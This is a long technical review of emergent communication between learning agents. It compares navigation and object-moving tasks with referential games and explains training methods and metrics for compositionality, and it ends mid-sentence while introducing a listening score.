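# Emergent communication in navigation and object-moving tasks, compared with referential games

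## What it means for agents to develop a message code

Emergent communication is the branch of machine learning in which software agents develop signals among themselves because doing so earns them more reward on a shared task. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, treats it as learning to communicate through joint work on a task. A designer supplies a list of symbols, a task and a reward, but the symbols acquire their meanings only during training.

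In a simple example, one program, the speaker, receives the instruction "push the red square". A second program, the listener, stands on a grid that holds a red square, a red circle and a blue square. The listener can see the grid but not the instruction. The speaker cannot see the grid or move, so it can only send a message of one or more symbols from a fixed vocabulary, such as A, B, C and D. These symbols have no meaning at the start. The listener moves around the grid and may push objects. The round, called an episode, ends when the listener has pushed the red square or run out of time. Both programs then get the same reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *gComm* (Hazra and Dixit, 2021) is a test environment built on this pattern, with a listener that can step in four directions and push, pull, pick up and drop objects.

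Each program has a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next actions based on what it has observed. Here the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights. The speaker chooses messages, and the listener chooses moves. Training adjusts the weights of both networks so that the programs earn reward more often. The programs have developed a message code once the speaker's messages vary with the instruction and the listener's moves vary with the message in a way that earns reward.

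### The listener's decision problem

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, describes the listener's position with a few quantities. The state is everything true of the world at a given moment, including the task. The observation is the part that reaches the listener: the grid and the message. An action is one move, and the transition function gives the next state from the present state and the action, so that a step changes the listener's position and a push changes the square's. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

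E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes late rewards worth less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount therefore favours the shorter route. When the reward is sparse, as it is here, every term in the sum except the last is zero.

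Neither program sees the whole state, and both share one reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model for this situation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each agent acts on its own history of observations. The model already covers messages, since sending a symbol is an action by the speaker and the symbol becomes part of what the listener observes. It is hard to solve, however. A single agent that sees everything can find its best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the decentralised version takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case. In practice, designers let the policies improve by trial and error and accept the result.

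The task becomes a referential game if the three objects lie in front of the listener and it only has to point at one instead of walking to it. Referential games descend from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The episode ends after the listener's single action, so transitions don't matter and the return is just one reward, with no later rewards to discount. If the speaker's policy stays fixed, the listener faces what Murphy calls a contextual bandit. It observes a context, picks an option and collects a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next context.

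A listener is much more likely to succeed by chance in a referential game than in an object-moving task. If it points at random among three objects, it succeeds one time in three. If it has to move an object using six possible actions over ten steps, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible action sequences. Many of those push the right square, but on a large grid an untrained listener may almost never find one.

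### How the speaker learns

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates, layer by layer, how a small change in each weight would change the final error. A discrete message interrupts this calculation. A small change in the speaker's weights might raise the probability of sending A from 0.50 to 0.51, but the speaker still sends either A or B, with nothing in between, so there is no slope for backpropagation to calculate at that step.

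One way round this is to treat each message as a gamble and reinforce the gambles that paid. The speaker computes its probabilities, draws a message at random and waits for the episode to finish. It then changes its weights φ by the rule

φ ← φ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(m | g)

where g is the goal, m the message it sent, R the return, α a step size and b a baseline, usually a running average of past returns. The last factor is the direction in which m becomes more probable for that goal. After a better episode than usual the weights move that way, and after a worse one they move the opposite way. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method.

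For example, suppose the speaker is equally likely to send A or B for "push the red square", the baseline is 0.2, the step size is 1, and the only weights are the two scores that determine these probabilities. If the speaker sends A, the probability of A rises to 0.69 if the episode succeeds and drops to 0.45 if it fails.

The expected return is the sum of π(m | g) R(m) over all messages m. Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of this sum equals the average of R(m) ∇ log π(m | g) over the messages the speaker sends, so sampled episodes give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Subtracting from R(m) a baseline that does not depend on the message leaves the average unchanged and reduces the variance of the estimate.

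This method does not use a derivative of R. The speaker needs only its own probabilities and the reward, with no access to the listener's internal workings, so the listener could be a different kind of network, a lookup table or a person. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) note in *EGG*, which presents a software toolkit for such games, that the method works even when the reward is just a right-or-wrong score.

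Learning a message code from reward is noisy because one number has to summarize the whole episode. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, point out that the number of possible messages grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length. With 10,000 symbols and messages 14 symbols long, trial and error has to search 10⁵⁶ possible messages. Acting tasks add more noise, because a good message followed by a clumsy push scores zero, just as a bad message does. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) attributes the difficulty of credit assignment for messages to sparse, noisy reward.

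Recent referential games reduce this problem in ways that depend on the listener making a single choice. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), the speaker's weights don't change after a failure because the update is multiplied by a reward of zero, but the listener then sees the right object and learns from it as from a labelled example. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) keeps REINFORCE but replaces the 0-or-1 reward with the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the correct colour. This reward is much finer-grained, but the training program has to read the listener's probabilities to compute it. Both methods need one right answer to reveal or score. A listener that must walk to a square and push it usually has several good next moves, none of them labelled as correct.

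The other way to train the speaker is to pass gradients back from the listener through the message. The usual method is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016).

1. The speaker computes a probability pᵢ for each symbol, takes its logarithm and adds random noise gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel. Picking the symbol with the highest total is then exactly the same as drawing at random with probabilities pᵢ.
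2. Alongside that hard choice the speaker computes a soft version, a set of fractions that sum to one: yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ). The constant τ is the temperature.
3. The listener receives only the hard choice, an ordinary discrete symbol.
4. On the way back, the training program proceeds as if the soft version had gone out. It carries the error through the listener's network to y, and from y into the speaker's weights.

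The temperature τ sets how much the soft message differs from a real symbol. If the totals for A and B are 1 and 0, the soft message is 0.73 of A and 0.27 of B at τ = 1, but 0.99995 of A at τ = 0.1. But a nearly hard choice has a slope that is close to zero almost everywhere and very steep where the choice switches from one symbol to the other. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) still describes the trade-off as low bias but high variance at small τ.

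Havrylov and Titov object to the simpler method of sending the fractions themselves, because real numbers let the speaker send far more information than a symbol can hold, and a code developed with them may fail once the channel becomes discrete. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) had accepted that risk earlier in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sending real-valued messages with added noise during training and converting them to bits afterwards.

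Both versions require the training program to hold both networks at once and compute derivatives through the listener's. Foerster and colleagues call this centralised learning with decentralised execution, because after training only the discrete symbols pass between the agents. This requirement is no obstacle for robots that learn together in a simulator, but Brandizzi doubts that gradients passing directly through the channel much resemble how people learn from each other.

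In a referential game, everything after the message happens inside the listener's network, so the error can flow back to the speaker without interruption. But in a grid world the listener acts on an environment, and the movement of a square has no derivative with respect to the symbol the speaker sent. The gradient has to start instead at the probabilities the listener gave to its actions, which vary smoothly with the message. The speaker then receives the change in the message that would have made the rewarded actions more probable. This signal carries more information than a single number, but it still depends on the listener's trial and error, so it is subject to the noise of the long episode.

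### Two learners at once

R(m) depends on the listener's current policy, so it can change as the listener learns. If the listener tends to approach the red square on hearing A, then A is a good message for that goal, and the speaker shifts towards it. Meanwhile, a few lucky episodes with another goal may have moved the listener towards reading A as "blue circle", leaving the speaker's evidence out of date. The listener has the same problem when the speaker changes how it uses messages. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary because the rules each agent is learning change as the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues, whose agents learn by estimating the value of each action, switched off the usual replay of stored episodes because old episodes record a partner that no longer behaves that way.

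Foerster and colleagues also describe why it is so hard for agents to start developing a code. A useful message earns reward only if the listener interprets it correctly and acts on it; otherwise the speaker learns not to send it again. In an acting task, the chances of meeting these two conditions multiply, so if the listener picks the right object half the time and manages the push one time in ten, a useful message earns reward once in twenty episodes.

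According to Amato, two agents that use policy gradients and update at the same time on the same episodes follow the same gradient as a single system would, and under mild assumptions they reach a local optimum. This is because the probability of a message and the actions that follow it is the product of the two policies, so its logarithm is a sum in which each agent's weights appear only in that agent's terms. Agents that each learn action values separately have no comparable guarantee.

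Learning can stall while the agents still perform poorly. If the speaker sends symbols at random, the listener does best to ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, every message brings the same expected reward. Neither agent can then improve by changing its behavior alone.

### What the symbols come to mean

Messages in these tasks are normally cheap talk, meaning they have no direct effect on the world or the reward. The alternative, costly signalling, attaches a small penalty to each message. A symbol in cheap talk affects the reward only through what the listener does in response, so the symbols are interchangeable. With four goals and one symbol for each, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 perfect codes, all with the same reward, and two pairs of agents that train separately have no reason to settle on the same one.

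The codes can also differ in kind. Take two colours and two shapes, and the vocabulary A to D.

| Object | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|
| red square | AC | A |
| red circle | AD | B |
| blue square | BC | C |
| blue circle | BD | D |

In the compositional code, A stands for red, B for blue, C for square and D for circle, and the meaning of a message follows from its parts. The holistic code has a separate name for each object, with no reusable parts. Agents can earn full reward on these four objects with either code. If the blue circle never appeared in training, its compositional name, BD, would be a new message made of familiar symbols, so a listener might be able to interpret it. Its holistic name, D, would never have been used. The compositional code also needs fewer symbols. For ten colours and ten shapes, it needs 20, while the holistic code needs 100. But a success-or-failure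 reward does not favour the compositional code as long as the channel has room for the holistic one, and Brandizzi sees the large memory of neural networks as encouraging holistic shortcuts. Researchers have therefore devised separate scores for the structure of a code.

Grounding is the link between a symbol and something outside the code. Hazra and Dixit use the word for the link between messages and what the listener sees and does, so that a symbol refers to red things on the grid or makes the listener push. Havrylov and Titov use it for bringing the invented code closer to a human language. They warn that a code can match the statistics of English while its word "red" refers to something quite different.

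Even in the perceptual sense, success is weak evidence of a shared meaning. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) observes that most studies do not check whether agents that coordinate also interpret their symbols the same way. If every red object in training is also small, the speaker may use A to mean red while the listener takes it to mean small. They will earn full reward until a large red square appears.

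What a symbol can mean also depends on what the speaker sees. In the opening example, the speaker sees only the instruction, so its messages can describe the task and the target but not the route. If it could also see the grid, the same four letters could come to mean left, right, forward and push.

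## The referential game, where the listener only picks an object

David Lewis's signalling game comes from his book *Convention* (1969), which addresses an old puzzle about language. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, yet people could hardly have agreed on the first words by talking. Lewis answered that a convention needs no agreement. It is a regular pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group, and a different pattern could have worked just as well. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this arguably still the received view in philosophy.

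The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the game with a series of British invasions, some by land and some by sea. A lookout can see which way the invaders are coming but can only send one of two signals. The defenders see the signal but not the invaders, and must go either to the border or to the shore. The lookout and the defenders both want the defenders to end up in the right place. Lewis called any arrangement in which each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act a signalling system. This example has two such systems, since either signal can be the one used for land, with the other used for sea.

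*Communication and Representation* (2020) gives Lewis's own names for the two players, the communicator and the audience. In this game, the audience acts on the world only once, and each state has exactly one right act. The same conditions hold in referential games, where the act is choosing among objects.

Lewis's players are rational people who reason about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later replaced them with much simpler learners, and Barrett (2006) investigated how well such learners learn to communicate. In the simplest scheme, each agent draws a ball from an urn to decide what to do, and after a success it adds another ball of the same kind. With two states and two signals, these agents always approach a signalling system. With more states they can get stuck. For example, the speaker might send A in states 1 and 2, and use B and C interchangeably in state 3. When the listener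 receives A, it can only guess between two acts, so the pair succeeds in two rounds out of three if the states are equally common. Neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

### The game for neural networks

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) defines the discriminative version of the game, which is now standard. In the notation used here, a round goes as follows.

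1. The program draws a target t from a set of objects and shows it to the speaker.
2. The speaker sends a message m.
3. The program mixes the target with K other objects, the distractors. Together they form the candidate set C.
4. The listener sees m and C and picks one candidate, c.
5. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if c = t and 0 otherwise.

Training tries to maximize the average reward,

J = E[ Σₘ P(m | t) Q(t | m, C) ]

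where P is the speaker's policy, Q is the listener's, and the average runs over targets and candidate sets. A listener that ignores the message scores 1/(K + 1). Nothing in the formula rewards a full description of the target. A message only has to separate the target from the distractors that happen to be present.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, contrasts this with the generative, or reconstruction, game, where the listener has no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message. The paper also distinguishes games by what the speaker sees. A speaker that sees the distractors can tailor its message to rule them out, while one that sees only the target needs a message that works against distractors in general.

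An early neural experiment by Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw the same two photographs, but only the speaker knew which was the target. One of the two speaker networks the researchers tried won 99% of rounds with two symbols, although it had up to 100 available. They interpreted the two symbols as a noisy split between living and non-living things.

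The speaker must have been comparing the two photographs, as if the symbols meant "the brighter one" and "the darker one". If the symbol depended only on the target, a two-symbol code would give both photographs the same symbol at least half the time, and the agents could win at most 75% of rounds. Lazaridou and colleagues then gave the agents different photographs of the same kinds of things, so that the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. The same network still won 92% of rounds with two symbols. This is above the 75% limit, so the speaker must still have been comparing the photographs, using something more general than the details of one photograph.

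### Thirty-two objects and a code for colour alone

*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) used a much simpler game. Its 32 objects combine 8 colours with 4 shapes. The networks receive each object as a list of twelve 0s and 1s, with one 1 for its colour and another for its shape, so the agents don't have to learn to process images. The speaker sees only the target and sends two symbols from a vocabulary of 8, which allows 64 messages, twice the number of objects. The listener chooses among five candidates, so chance is 20%.

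If the speaker names only the colour, the listener can rule out every candidate of another colour and guess among the rest. Of the 31 possible distractors, 3 share the target's colour. If the program draws four distractors at random without repeats, the probability that k of them share the target's colour is C(3, k) × C(28, 4 − k) / C(31, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

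| Distractors of the target's colour | Probability | Chance of a correct guess | Contribution to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1% | 1 | 65.1% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 1/2 | 15.6% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1/3 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1/4 | 0.02% |

The contributions add up to 82%, so the agents can earn most of the available reward with eight messages that carry no information about shape. Agents that encoded only shape would win 63% of rounds. These figures depend on the distractors. If exactly one distractor always shared the target's colour, agents that encoded only colour would win just half the time.

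Li and Bowling's agents do learn about shape, and reach about 97% success. But the reward also changes little when a nearly complete code has a small flaw. If two objects share one message, this causes a failure only when one of them is the target (1 round in 16), the other is among the distractors (4 times in 31) and the listener guesses wrong (half the time). The flaw lowers the success rate by 0.4 percentage points.

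Li and Bowling's main question was whether a code becomes more orderly if the speaker has to keep teaching it to new listeners. To confirm that orderly codes are easier to teach, they first wrote a perfectly compositional code by hand and made 100 scrambled versions of it. New listeners learned the original much faster. Then they let codes develop from reward. In one condition, a speaker trained with the same listener for 300,000 updates. In the other, an untrained listener replaced the old one every 6,000 updates, so the speaker worked with 50 listeners in turn.

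Success was about the same in both conditions, but the structure of the codes differed. Topographic similarity is high when similar objects get similar messages, and it reaches 1 for the handmade code. It rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. These are averages over 1,000 runs, so the difference is reliable, but it is modest. Even with resets, most codes were far from compositional. The table shows part of an unusually orderly code from the reset condition (0.97) and part of the most orderly code from the condition without resets (0.83).

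| Object | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | hc | bf |
| blue square | hg | hf |
| blue triangle | hb | gf |
| green triangle | db | gh |
| pink triangle | fb | gh |

In the reset code, h means blue and b in second place means triangle. The other code has a similar pattern, with f for blue, but the green and pink triangles have the same name.

Li and Bowling attribute the effect to disruption. Each reset cuts training success to 20%, so the speaker gets little reward for its old messages. A small bonus for randomness in the training objective then has more influence, and the speaker tries other messages, some of which may be easier for the new listener to learn. Two other results fit this explanation. When the researchers replaced ten listeners one at a time, success never dropped far and topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56, but when they replaced all ten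 at once, similarity reached 0.59. And when they halved the randomness bonus, resets showed no benefit. Other approaches, such as the obverter method, instead change how the speaker chooses its messages.

### When compositional codes fail to appear

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied what it takes for a compositional code to develop. Their game is a short dialogue about 64 objects, which vary in colour, style and shape, with four values for each. The answerer sees the object, while the questioner knows only which two attributes to report, such as colour and shape. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner names the two values, which a random guess would get right one time in 16.

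The agents trained on 80% of the objects and did almost perfectly on those in every condition. The other 20% were new combinations of familiar values, and success on these depended on how the agents were restricted.

| Questioner's vocabulary | Answerer's vocabulary | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
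| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object in the training set its own name, split across its two answers, but objects outside the training set had no such name. For example, a red filled triangle could be symbol 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1.

The answerer gave each pair of attribute values a two-symbol sequence, and the second symbol meant nothing without the first. This code wasn't compositional, even though a vocabulary of 12 looks ideal for a compositional code when there are 12 attribute values. The answerer knew from the first question which two attributes mattered, so it had only 16 pairs of values to distinguish, and its two answers could form 144 sequences.

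An answerer with four symbols and no memory must treat each question separately. One symbol from the questioner came to mean "colour?", and the answer 1 to that question always meant blue. Kottur and colleagues conclude that a compositional code develops only when the agents have an explicit need for it. But they shrank the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. The test also covered only about 13 objects.

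In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should repeat such experiments with many more objects before drawing conclusions about generalization. They used a reconstruction game, partly because codes in discrimination games depend on the number and choice of distractors. Their objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and they held back 10% of the combinations for testing. Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of possible objects (correlation 0.86), from poor with few objects to almost perfect with many. The effect remained when they fixed the number of training examples, so it came from the variety of combinations, not just extra practice.

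More compositional codes did not generalize better. Chaabouni and colleagues compared codes within 141 combinations of object set and channel size, and found a significant correlation between compositionality and accuracy in only 4. In one setting they examined closely, codes with over 98% accuracy on new objects had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes a common test of compositionality, which checks whether agents that have met other blue things and other square things can refer to a blue square the first time they meet one. Given these results, passing the test shows that the agents generalize, but not that their code is compositional.

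One of the codes suggests how this is possible. Its messages used three symbols to describe two attributes, which we can call colour and shape. The last symbol mostly indicated colour, the middle one mostly indicated shape, and the first helped with both when the others were ambiguous. When the researchers scrambled the first two symbols, the listener still got the colour right 89% of the time. When they scrambled only the middle one, it always got the colour right. The code has reusable parts, although they don't correspond neatly to single meanings. A truly holistic code could generalize like this only by luck.

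New listeners did learn compositional codes faster. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was as high as 0.87, in line with Li and Bowling's result for handmade codes. But *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov, 2020) reports two experiments in which non-compositional codes did as well or better on both generalization and learning speed, depending on the task.

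Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, finds a starker problem in the simple learners that philosophers use. In the conventional models, the receiver can respond correctly to every two-part signal without learning anything about the parts. It learns a separate response to each whole signal, so what it learns about "blue circle" doesn't help it with "blue square". Freeborn builds new models in which receivers do learn the parts. The recurrent networks in the experiments above can apply what they learn from one message to another because they read messages symbol by symbol, using the same weights each time.

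### Photographs and a thousand candidates

One objection to these experiments is that the inputs are too simple. Unlike a photograph, a list of 0s and 1s gives the agents colour and shape as already separate attributes.

*Emergent Communication at Scale* largely answers this objection. It uses 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects, and 200,000 celebrity faces from CelebA. A network trained beforehand turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, so the agents don't learn to process images from scratch. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained agents without such a network, and the agents could still communicate about kinds of objects that were absent from training.

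The speaker in Chaabouni and colleagues' game sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about 10 trillion messages. The listener chooses among as many as 1,024 photographs, and with that many, a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time. Raising the number of candidates from 20 to 1,024 made training unstable and cut average training accuracy from 98.9% to 76.0%. Adding a penalty that stops the speaker's policy from changing too quickly raised accuracy with 1,024 candidates to 98.3%.

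Testing with more candidates can also reveal differences between agents, much as adding another blue distractor can show that a code names only colour. Agents trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all scored above 99.7% on new photographs when tested with 16 candidates. When tested with 1,024, they scored 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1% respectively. Most earlier referential games used fewer than 20 candidates, so their high scores may hide similar differences.

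Even the best of these codes worked much less well on a new kind of photograph. When agents trained on ImageNet played with the celebrity faces without further training, their average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%. That is still far above chance, but the results varied widely. One pair of agents scored 27.9% on faces and another 68.5%, although their ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 percentage points. Topographic similarity did not predict performance on new images either, as its correlation with test accuracy was below 0.1 on both datasets.

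Even with realistic photographs, the listener still makes a single choice. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that later work study interaction with an environment, starting with small grid worlds.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Simple referential games are still in regular use. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses the discriminative game because it is one of the simplest systems the field studies. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025), which looks for the smallest meaningful pieces of messages, uses both lists of 0s and 1s and pictures of coloured shapes. In one version of its picture game, the speaker has to indicate a set of images that share a concept, such as red squares, and the listener sees different examples of that concept. Other games involve two objects and their positions. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional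 Representations* (2025) uses a reconstruction game with images, and passes the code through successive generations of learners to favour compositional structure.

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, from November 2026, examines whether a population comes to share one code. Each message is a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In the experiment with celebrity faces, ten agents took turns as speaker and listener, and the listener chose among ten faces. After 2 million rounds they succeeded 97.4% of the time, and two agents describing the same scene used the same symbol 82.7% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, they still succeeded 88.5% of the time, but agreement between speakers fell to 13.8%. The listeners had learned a separate code for each speaker, which shows that a population can succeed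 often without sharing a language.

The shared codes were easier to learn. In a version of the game with colours, a newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the least uniform codes but fewer than 5,000 to learn the most uniform ones. The method also worked with 1,000 agents, which reached 95.9% success and 92.0% agreement when choosing between two candidates.

These speakers see the distractors and choose a symbol that fits the target better than it fits the distractors. Without this comparison, success fell to 38.1% on faces and to 9.7% on photographs of everyday scenes, where chance is 10%. The symbols matched combinations of attributes rather than single ones. For example, speakers used one symbol for faces that were smiling, young and blond, and another for grey-haired men. Since each message is only one symbol, the experiment can't show whether the agents would combine symbols to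 describe new faces.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the game to models that have already learned human language from text and images. It prompts them, without further training, to develop variants of language suited to the task, and measures how efficient the variants are and how hard they are for outsiders to interpret. Because the models already know a language, they adapt it instead of developing a code from nothing.

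## How a message code is measured

If two agents earn more reward with a message channel than without one, that is good evidence of communication in a referential game, because the listener only chooses an object. In a navigation or object-moving task, this gain is weaker evidence for comparing two training methods, because the listener with the higher reward may just be better at walking or pushing.

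Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that the speaker's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message makes the listener behave differently than it would with an empty message. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the scores then in use and found that most measured only signalling.

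The usual measure of signalling is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells an observer about another. For goals g and messages m it is

I(g; m) = Σ p(g, m) log [ p(g, m) / (p(g) p(m)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of goal and message. It is zero if the messages are unrelated to the goals. With four equally likely goals and a separate symbol for each, it is 2 bits, and if the goals share two symbols between them, it is 1 bit.

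### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues tested whether signalling can develop without listening. Two agents played a one-move game. In each round, the program drew two new tables of random payoffs, which both agents saw. The agents exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Since each agent both spoke and acted, the researchers measured signalling by speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

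In games with two actions and four possible messages, speaker consistency was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so one agent seemed to be announcing its moves. But changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's actions in 89% of these games, and in 99.9% of games with eight actions.

The researchers then trained new agents, each of which received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. An agent's messages could no longer influence its partner, but speaker consistency was still 0.20 and the average reward hardly changed.

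The cause was that each agent's network computed its action and its message from the same hidden layer. The agent could choose good actions only if this layer separated situations that called for different actions, so the messages computed from it also differed. Speaker consistency was 0.17 even when the researchers did not train the message output. When they gave actions and messages separate networks, it fell to 0.03. The agents also had little reason to use the messages, because they could already predict each other's actions about as well from the payoff tables.

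A speaker that only sends messages has no action output to cause this accident, but its messages can still go unused. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025), the messages tracked the state of the environment, yet the agents coordinated less well than a version whose internal models were directly connected. The paper attributes this to the agents' policies making poor use of what the messages represented.

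### Topographic similarity

Signalling scores show whether messages carry information, but not how the code is organised. Topographic similarity, the score that Li and Bowling used, measures that. For every pair of objects i and j, the researcher computes a distance between the meanings and a distance between the messages, and then correlates the two lists:

topographic similarity = corr( d(gᵢ, gⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ) ), over all pairs i < j

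Papers often measure the distance between two meanings by counting the attributes that differ, and the distance between two messages by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Most papers use Spearman's correlation between these two sets of distances, which compares their ranks instead of the distances themselves.

A compositional code for four objects might use aa for red circle, ab for red square, ba for blue circle and bb for blue square. A holistic code for the same objects might use aa for red circle, bb for red square, ab for blue circle and ba for blue square.

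| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, first code | Symbols that differ, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The distances match exactly for the first code, so its score is 1. For the second, each list of distances has a mean of 4/3. The products of the deviations from the mean sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each list sum to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) / (4/3) = −0.5. Correlating the ranks instead gives the same result because each list contains only two different values.

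There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects. Eight of them score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so a random code has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. The test is informative only with more objects.

The second code isn't entirely without structure either. Its first symbol gives the shape (a for circle, b for square), and the object is red if the two symbols match and blue if they differ. Topographic similarity misses this regularity. Positional disentanglement, a score that Chaabouni and colleagues introduced in 2020, picks up part of it by looking at one position in the message at a time. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) gives it as

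(1/K) Σₖ (I₁ − I₂) / (I₁ + ε)

where K is the message length, I₁ is the mutual information between the symbol in position k and the attribute it says most about, I₂ is the same for the runner-up, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first code scores 1. The second scores 0.5, because its first position gives the shape but its second position, taken alone, says nothing about either attribute. A related score, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, ignores position and asks whether each symbol is specific to one attribute. The first code scores 0 on it, since the number of a's in a message says as much about colour as about shape.

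Recent criticism is mainly about compositional codes that score too low. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that synonyms and free word order both lower topographic similarity, although human languages have both. In the compositional code from the introduction, A means red, B blue, C square and D circle. If the speaker uses a synonym, E, for red when the object is a square, the score drops from 1 to 0.71, even though every symbol still has one fixed meaning. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) makes the same objection and reports separate scores for synonyms, words with several meanings and freedom of word order. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) adds a version for fused attributes, where one unit expresses two things, as the -s in "walks" marks both person and number.

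Even a perfect code without synonyms can score below 1. For example, the messages aba and bab, which each encode three attributes, differ in all three positions, but aba becomes bab in only two edits, by deleting the first a and adding a b at the end. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) therefore reports each code's score as a fraction of what a perfect code would score on the same objects.

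### Context independence

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed a stricter test for their acting task. Context independence measures how nearly each concept, such as red or circle, has one symbol of its own. For each concept c, let s(c) be the symbol s for which p(c | s) is highest. Then

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(s(c) | c) × p(c | s(c))

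where |C| is the number of concepts and the sum runs over all of them. The score is 1 only if each concept always has the same symbol and that symbol stands for nothing else.

To estimate these probabilities, the researcher has to work out which symbol goes with which concept. The data only pair whole messages with whole lists of concepts, such as ab with "red, square". Bogin and colleagues therefore use IBM Model 1, a machine translation method that matches words across pairs of translated sentences.

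1. Every symbol starts out equally likely to go with every concept.
2. For each message, the program divides the credit for each concept among the symbols in the message, in proportion to the current probabilities.
3. It adds up the credit from all messages and turns the totals into new probabilities p(c | s).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle, and then does the same with the roles of symbols and concepts exchanged to get p(s | c).

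In the code aa, ab, ba, bb, the symbol a means red in first position and circle in second. IBM model 1 ignores position, so p(red | a) and p(circle | a) are equal. Both are 0.375 after one pass and settle at 0.5 with more passes. The reverse probability, p(a | red), rises from 0.75 towards 1. Red therefore contributes 1 × 0.5, as does each of the other three concepts, so the code scores 0.5 even though its topographic similarity is perfect. The code with four separate symbols, A to D, scores 1 on both measures.

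A low score therefore doesn't show that a code lacks structure. Synonyms also lower the score. Bogin and colleagues warn that the score depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so it can be compared only between experiments that use the same number of each.

The alignment step also has weaknesses. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* tested IBM models on artificial languages with known parts and found that they tended to produce spurious pairings. In the emergent codes it examined, the smallest meaningful units averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so treating each symbol as a word is unreliable. *CtD* (2026) still reports context independence as one of five scores for compositionality.

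### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues propose a score for listening. The researcher freezes the situation, gives the listener each possible message in turn and records how its action probabilities change. Over T test situations, the causal influence of communication is

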